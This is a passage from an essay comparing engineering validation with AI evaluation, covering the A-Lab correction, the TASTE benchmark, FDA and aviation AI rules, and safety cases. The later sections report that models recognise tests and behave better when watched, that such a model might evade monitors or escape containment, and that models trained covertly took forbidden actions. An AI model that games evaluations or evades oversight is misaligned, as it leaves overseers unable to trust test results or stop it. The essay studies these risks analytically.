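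*Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) disputed the A-Lab's results. According to Chemistry World, the paper concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

The A-Lab's team partly conceded more than two years after its original paper. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues wrote that by "new" they had meant new to their prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They re-analysed the diffraction patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 successes, but could not settle the other four from diffraction alone. They removed one more compound because the training data had included it by mistake, so it did not test the system's predictions.

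That leaves 36 successes from 57 targets, or 63 per cent, which is still impressive for a laboratory that ran by itself. But the hand analysis reinterpreted the same diffraction patterns, and measuring the products with a different technique would have provided stronger evidence. The team could more easily have avoided much of the argument over novelty by writing down in advance which databases and journals it would search before calling a compound new.

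*The Precursor Genome*, a later dataset from the A-Lab, makes a more modest claim that other chemists can check more easily. It covers 1,035 reactions between pairs of starting materials. For each reaction, it gives the measured temperatures, the masses that went in and came out, and the instrument settings. Oberkampf and Trucano ask for the same kind of record in a validation experiment.

Chemists also use machine learning to decide which candidate crystals are worth a closer calculation. Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to evaluate machine learning crystal stability predictions*, warn of two gaps between the usual tests and real use. Many tests measure how well a program predicts a crystal's formation energy, the energy difference between the crystal and its separate elements. But stability depends on a much smaller difference, between the crystal's energy and that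 of competing compounds. If the formation energy is 2,000 units and the crystal beats its competitors by 15, an error of 1 per cent, or 20 units, is enough to make a stable crystal look unstable. Tests on known materials can also be a poor guide to how well a program will do on the unfamiliar candidates that a search turns up.

### Judging work that nobody has done

Sometimes people have to make a decision before any experiment is possible, for example about which research project to fund. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research as experienced researchers do. They made the test as follows:

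1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions.
2. Four researchers, from a group of ten, each scored every proposal for a question from 1 to 5.
3. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs, revised their scores and stated how confident they were.
4. Baig and colleagues selected 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher had scored one at least two points above the other. That researcher's preference counted as the right answer.

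Before the discussions, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53 per cent of the time, barely above chance. After discussion, agreement among confident judgements was 68 per cent. Baig and colleagues estimate agreement at 77 per cent for the final 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the researcher's choice 60 per cent of the time. Swapping the order of the two proposals could shift a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points.

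Even the 60 per cent may be partly luck. A model guessing at random on 92 pairs would score 50 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of about 5 points. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and the best of 19 random guessers would typically score about 60 per cent. The same bias makes the best of many computed brackets look stronger than it is. But Fable 5's score rose from 48 to 60 per cent when it did more reasoning, and it improved by the same amount when it had to score proposals one at a time, which is some evidence of real skill. None of the other 18 models did clearly better than guessing.

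These results are hard to interpret because the models were graded against researchers' opinions. A physicist who disagreed with Astra could redo the calculation and find out who was right. Nobody has carried out the 135 projects, so a model that disagrees with the researchers may be wrong or may have seen something they missed. The researchers also had only 90 minutes to score 15 proposals alone, or six minutes per proposal. A reader of *TASTE* on the online forum LessWrong objected that this was too little time to judge them properly, which seems right.

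The results of doing the research would make a better answer key. *TasteVal* (2026) scores research judgement against experimental results instead of opinions, and the best model it tested did better than the human experts. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of research but did far worse on concrete approaches. This design properly withholds the result from the models, but it rewards them for predicting what researchers will do, so a proposal better than anything researchers tried would get a low score.

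Models seem weakest at choosing research questions. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026), the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. Chandra and colleagues have a similar impression from physics, where agents asked to propose new problems tend to focus on details that people find uninteresting.

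### A thousand claims

Even a good experiment will confirm many false claims if most of the claims it tests are false. Suppose researchers test 1,000 claims with an experiment that confirms 80 per cent of the true ones (its statistical power) and 5 per cent of the false ones.

| True claims among the 1,000 | True claims confirmed | False claims confirmed | Share of confirmed claims that are true |
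|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 10 | 8 | about 50 | 14% |

The experiment is equally good in both rows, but the second row is worse because it started with more bad guesses, and AI makes guesses easy to produce. A certificate avoids this problem. If an AI proposed a million counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture and only one was right, checking the algebra would rule out all the others.

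Without a certificate, the best remedy is to repeat the experiment with new data. In the second row, only about 58 claims need a repeat. About 6 true claims and 2 or 3 false ones would pass again, so roughly 72 per cent of the claims that passed both times would be true. A second AI's analysis of the same data would not have this effect, because any fluke in the data would still be there.

The 5 per cent chance of confirming a false claim also applies only if researchers chose their analysis before seeing the data. An agent can easily try 20 analyses and report the best. If the claim is false and the analyses are independent, the chance that at least one confirms it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. Analyses of one dataset overlap, so the chance is lower in practice, but still well above 5 per cent. Setting the criterion in advance prevents the agent from picking an analysis by its result.

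The volume of submissions has already caused trouble at arXiv, where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in eight years, then roughly doubled again in two. In September 2026, arXiv's staff and volunteer moderators also received almost 9,000 support tickets. On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month, which it calls a stopgap while it improves its moderation.

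*How can research platforms deal with the 'slop' deluge?* (Jones, 2026) describes how the limit has sharpened a debate about protecting the scientific literature. Avasthi (2026) objects that the amount of science entering the record now depends on how much time moderators have rather than how much science people do. Even rejected papers count towards the limit.

The objection is fair, because the limit applies equally to careful and careless papers. The limit also raises the share of true claims only if people hold back their weakest papers. Merely halving the number of claims in the table would halve the confirmed ones, both true and false, and leave the last column unchanged. Someone with ten drafts may hold back the weakest, or may submit the two with the most striking results, which are also the most likely to be partly due to error.

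### No safety factor for a claim

Engineers' practices of withholding results, setting criteria in advance and measuring independently work for any claim that a calculation or an experiment can test. But some of their other protections depend on having a physical product. An engineer who doubts a strength calculation can add a safety margin by making the part 50 per cent stronger, which isn't possible with a scientific claim.

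The nearest equivalent to a safety factor is to demand stronger evidence. If researchers cut the rate at which they confirm false claims from 5 to 0.5 per cent without collecting more data, the share of true claims they confirm falls from 80 to about 50 per cent. If 10 of the 1,000 claims are true, about 5 true and 5 false ones pass, so about half of the confirmed claims are true, up from 14 per cent. The stricter standard has a drawback, as a safety factor does, because it rejects about half of the true claims. It also doesn't protect against a mistake in the experiment itself, unlike a safety factor.

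Most science also has no equivalent of service experience. Airlines use their aircraft every day and inspectors look for cracks, but a false claim can remain in the literature until someone happens to rely on it. Critics disputed the A-Lab's *Nature* paper within months, yet the correction took more than two years. Very few of the 40,363 papers submitted to arXiv in September will get that much attention. An airliner needs a regulator's approval before it carries passengers, but researchers and AI agents can build on a claim the day it appears.

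## How far do engineering rules fit AI models themselves?

The regulators who must approve airliners and drugs before the public can use them are now adapting their rules to AI models. So far their drafts mostly suit models with one narrow job. A general-purpose model, which answers almost any question or works through almost any task on a computer, lacks several things that engineering rules depend on.

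### A drug regulator borrows from engineers

Between 2016 and 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handled more than 500 drug submissions with AI components, according to the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*. In January 2025 it proposed how companies should justify such models, in a draft called *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*. The draft applies to models that supply evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It leaves out models that search for new drugs and models that only save office work. A company would go through seven steps:

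1. State the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, including what other evidence will count.
3. Assess the model risk, from the model's influence on the decision and the consequences of a wrong one.
4. Plan how to show that the model is credible enough for that risk.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for its context of use.

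In a footnote, the FDA credits the ideas behind the first three steps to V&V 40, the ASME standard for simulations of medical devices, and notes that ASME wrote it for physics-based models.

The FDA illustrates these three steps with two invented cases. In one, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, so everyone in earlier trials spent 24 hours in hospital after a dose. The company now wants to use an AI model to identify low-risk patients, who would be sent home instead. Nothing else would inform that choice, so the model's influence is high, and because a wrong choice could kill someone, the model risk is high too.

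In the other case, an AI system uses photographs to check whether every vial of an injectable drug contains the right volume. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequences are again serious. But the factory also measures a sample from each batch, so the FDA rates the model's influence as low and the model risk as medium.

That rating is fair for a fault that affects a whole batch, because almost any sample would reveal it, but it is too generous for scattered faults. Suppose one vial in 100 is underfilled and the AI misses them all. A sample of 50 vials will include an underfilled one only about 40 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

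The draft departs from V&V 40 in the fourth step. Under V&V 40, device makers have to estimate the mesh error and show that their equations suit the device. A neural network has no mesh and solves no physics equations, so the FDA instead asks where the data came from, who labelled them, and whether they represent the patients or the factory in question. It wants companies to test the model on data that weren't used to develop it, for example from a different clinical trial. If a person will work with the model, the company should test the two together. The draft keeps only a few items from the engineers' list, including checking the code for mistakes. The FDA also avoids the word "validation" for one stage of the work, because AI developers often use it for the data they use to tune a model.

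Strain gauges on two hip stems provide evidence about three other sizes because the same equations of elasticity apply to all five. But with an AI model, the company can argue only that future patients will resemble the tested ones. The FDA therefore also wants companies to keep monitoring some models while they are in use, particularly in manufacturing, and to repeat parts of the assessment when the model or its inputs change.

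The guidance makes recommendations and will not bind companies even in its final form. The FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents*, which runs to 20 October 2026, does not yet list a final version. Henderson, in *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development*, adds that makers of AI medical devices can agree changes to a model with the FDA in advance, but that drug companies have no equivalent option. Eglovitch (2026), in *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*, reports that the FDA's drug centre plans a supplement on software assurance for AI systems in drug manufacturing and clinical studies.

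### Why the rules for flight software do not fit

Aviation began earlier, in 2019, when SAE International, a standards body for engineers, and its European counterpart EUROCAE set up a joint committee on AI. Its first report, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), examined whether existing aerospace standards were compatible with machine learning. According to the committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), they are not, because people cannot directly understand a learned model's complex design or trace its details back to the aircraft's requirements.

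The basic unit of a neural network shows the difficulty. A common type takes some numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, and calculates

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Training sets the weights w and the constant b. Under DO-178C, the usual standard for flight software, programmers link each part of the code to a requirement. But no engineer chose a weight of 0.37 to meet a requirement, and that weight may affect the network's response to every input. A reviewer could read the whole program that does the multiplying and adding without learning why the network recommends 36,000 feet.

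Measuring how much of the code the tests exercise doesn't help either. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons in a network to some degree. One test can therefore reach 100 per cent coverage, so engineers can't use the measure to judge whether they have tested enough.

The committee's answer is a new standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It adds a stage between designing the aircraft system and writing its software. Engineers specify what the model must do, collect and check the data, train the model and test it on separate data. They must then show that it still performs as well on the aircraft's computer, which is usually much less powerful than the machines used to train it.

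The first edition covers only supervised learning, in which people supply the right answers during training. The model must not keep learning in service, so the model that flies is the one engineers tested. The model also must not be used at levels A and B, the two most critical for flight software. The committee says this guards against the uncertainties of a new technology.

The amount of testing needed to show that failures are rare is another reason for the last limit. For level C failures, regulators usually want a rate below about one per 100,000 flight hours. About 300,000 hours of testing without a failure would support that, which is a lot but possible. Level A would take 3 billion hours, which is too many to test, so engineers have to rely on understanding and reviewing the design, and a neural network makes both difficult.

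The standard, ED-324, is late. The committee received about 1,800 comments on its first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026, but its page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, also objects to the draft's emphasis on how developers build a model. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency would rather see evidence about the finished model, such as its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and whether the data cover every valid input. The FAA is right that a careful process can still produce a bad model. But test results alone are not enough, because they overstate a model's performance if the test data were also in its training data, and only records of the process can rule that out.

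Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, has gone further towards binding rules. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the proposal covers assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work with them. The comment period closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026 EASA published a draft of further guidance, which extends to reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) and to systems that operate with little or no human intervention.

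### Arguing that a system is safe

AI companies have borrowed a more flexible tool, the safety case. It consists of a claim that a system is safe enough for a stated use, the evidence, and an argument that connects the two. British industry used safety cases before the Piper Alpha disaster made them much more widely known. On 6 July 1988, workers on this North Sea oil platform restarted a pump that was missing a safety valve, and the explosions and fires that followed killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended requiring every operator to show the regulator how it controls its major hazards. Britain made this a legal requirement for offshore platforms in 1992.

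A safety case suits a system for which no detailed rules exist, because the operator has to find the hazards instead of working through an inspector's list. The main criticism of safety cases is that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to collect evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, who helped show that separately written programs fail together, has warned about this bias.

The standard example of a flawed safety case is the one for the British air force's Nimrod aircraft. A Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the safety case was full of errors. Its writers had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had left about 40 per cent of the hazards they identified unresolved.

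Defenders of safety cases reply that the fault lies in how people write them. A written argument at least gives critics something definite to attack, and a regulator can require its writers to list what would prove each claim wrong. Haddon-Cave took a similar view and recommended shorter, clearer documents called "risk cases". The reply is convincing as long as someone independent has the time, access and authority to reject the argument, which is not the case when a company approves its own safety case.

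In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before continuing any of the most advanced reinforcement learning runs. The company described full safety cases as "an aspirational north star". It conceded that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

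OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes measures that could support such a case. The company trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. It requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

A safety case for a training run might claim that the model cannot escape containment, that monitors would detect an escape, and that staff could stop the model in time. Several safeguards, like an aircraft's duplicate computers, help much less if they tend to fail together. A model capable enough to escape containment is probably also better than average at evading the monitors.

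### Between the tested points

Engineers can check the equations of motion against a wing's measured lift at angles of attack of 2 and 4 degrees, then use the equations to predict its lift at 3 degrees. This works because the same equations apply at all three angles and the engineers know roughly where the air will separate from the wing.

Developers know exactly which equations a language model computes, mostly long chains of multiplications and additions, and they can verify that a chip carries them out correctly. The equations describe how the model produces an answer, but they don't establish whether the answer is true or safe. If a model refuses a dangerous request in two wordings, no known law guarantees that it will refuse it in a third. Developers have found that a model's average prediction error falls fairly smoothly as they use more computing power to train it, but that average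 is little help in predicting how the model will respond to a particular request.

Engineers can partly validate a small network by combining a proof with tests. Suppose they can prove that a network's suggested altitude never changes by more than 10 feet when the aircraft's weight changes by up to 100 kilograms. If they test it at intervals of 200 kilograms, every possible weight is within 100 kilograms of a tested one, so every suggestion is within 10 feet of one they have checked. Testing every combination of 100 values for each of four inputs would take 100 million runs, which is practical for a small network.

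This does not work for text. A 100-word request drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 words has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible forms. The distance between two requests also means little, since adding the word "not" can reverse the correct answer.

### No edge to the map

The engineers who assessed the damage to the shuttle Columbia could tell from the foam's volume that the strike was outside their test data. There is no agreed list of quantities that would show when a general-purpose model has left its tested range, and one user may ask it for a recipe, a contract and advice about two medicines within an hour.

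Medical regulators are looking for an alternative. The FDA has asked for comments on a "competency-based approach" to devices that use generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. American and British officials have also discussed frameworks that would suit such products better, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

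New versions also arrive quickly. The studies of AI-written code and of research proposals described earlier came out in the same year, yet one tested Claude Fable 5.1 and the other Claude Fable 5. Even so, a model can build up a lot of experience in a short time. A model that handles 10 million conversations a day reaches 300 million in a month, while the Airbus A320 series took decades to make 62 million flights. If nothing had gone wrong in those 300 million conversations, the developer could be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate was below one in 100 million.

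But this figure counts only failures that somebody notices. A crash is hard to miss, but a user may never discover that a confident answer was wrong. Most of the conversations are also routine, so they provide little evidence about rare and dangerous requests.

A developer also can't easily treat a new version as a small change to an old one. Thickening an aircraft's wing panel does not affect its brakes, but changing one behaviour of a model can affect unrelated ones. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code without telling the user, and it began to give harmful advice on unrelated subjects. Until someone can show which behaviours a change does not affect, much of the testing has to be repeated for each version.

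### When the model recognises the test

A wing bends the same way whether or not it is being tested, but some engineered products behave differently during tests. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and fully controlled pollution only during them. Researchers had exposed the difference by measuring the exhaust on the road. Volkswagen's programmers wrote that software deliberately, whereas an AI model can learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it.

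*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. Given one transcript of each, the best model rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. Newer models can probably do at least as well. Recognising a test can change how a model behaves. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, trained models not to take forbidden actions in secret, and the rate of such actions fell sharply. They also found that the models behaved better when they were aware of being tested, so part of the improvement may have come from the models recognising the tests.

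The effect on a safety estimate can be large. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, then

measured failure rate = true failure rate × share of tests not recognised

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and that it recognises nine tests in ten. Testers will see failures in only 0.1 per cent of their tests. Running ten times as many tests would make that figure more precise but no closer to 1 per cent. The 59-run rule and the calculations of flight hours without failure both depend on the tests being a fair sample of real use, so neither works here.

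### Giving the model a smaller job

The best counter-argument is that regulators approve a particular use of a model rather than the model itself. Limiting the model's inputs and outputs and specifying who checks the results can restore much of what engineering rules rely on and models otherwise lack.

Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, has done this with a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how the company chose a low-risk function, at level D, where the pilot always makes the decision. It documented the conditions in which the network would operate, the training data and the test results. The FAA then agreed on what evidence would show that the network met the rules. Ordinary software could also reject any altitude above the aircraft's ceiling, whatever the network recommended.

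Other regulators' proposals follow the same logic. EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation authorities that applicants should declare the limits of a system's operation and monitor it in service. It added that an AI tool may not need its own approval if someone fully and independently verifies all its output. Under the FDA's framework, a company with too little evidence for a model can reduce the model's influence on a decision, for example by requiring a doctor to agree before a patient is sent home.

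A general-purpose model can also do a narrow job. Suppose an airline uses one to sort safety reports into five categories, and software discards any output that is not one of the five. The worst result is a report in the wrong category. If the model missorts 20 out of 1,000 reports, the airline can be fairly sure that the model's error rate on similar reports is between 1 and 3 per cent. Whether the model can recognise a test matters much less here, because the airline can test it on real reports, which look the same whether or not anyone is grading the answers.

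This argument works for a large share of useful applications. It is much weaker for agents that write software, send messages and use other programs, and those tasks are among the main reasons people want general-purpose models. Software can easily check whether an altitude is too high, but deciding whether a long program is harmful can be as hard as writing it.

EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough either, since operators may trust a system too much or too little. Monitoring also has to be fast. OpenAI reports that a central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, but it could take much longer for anyone to notice a problem.
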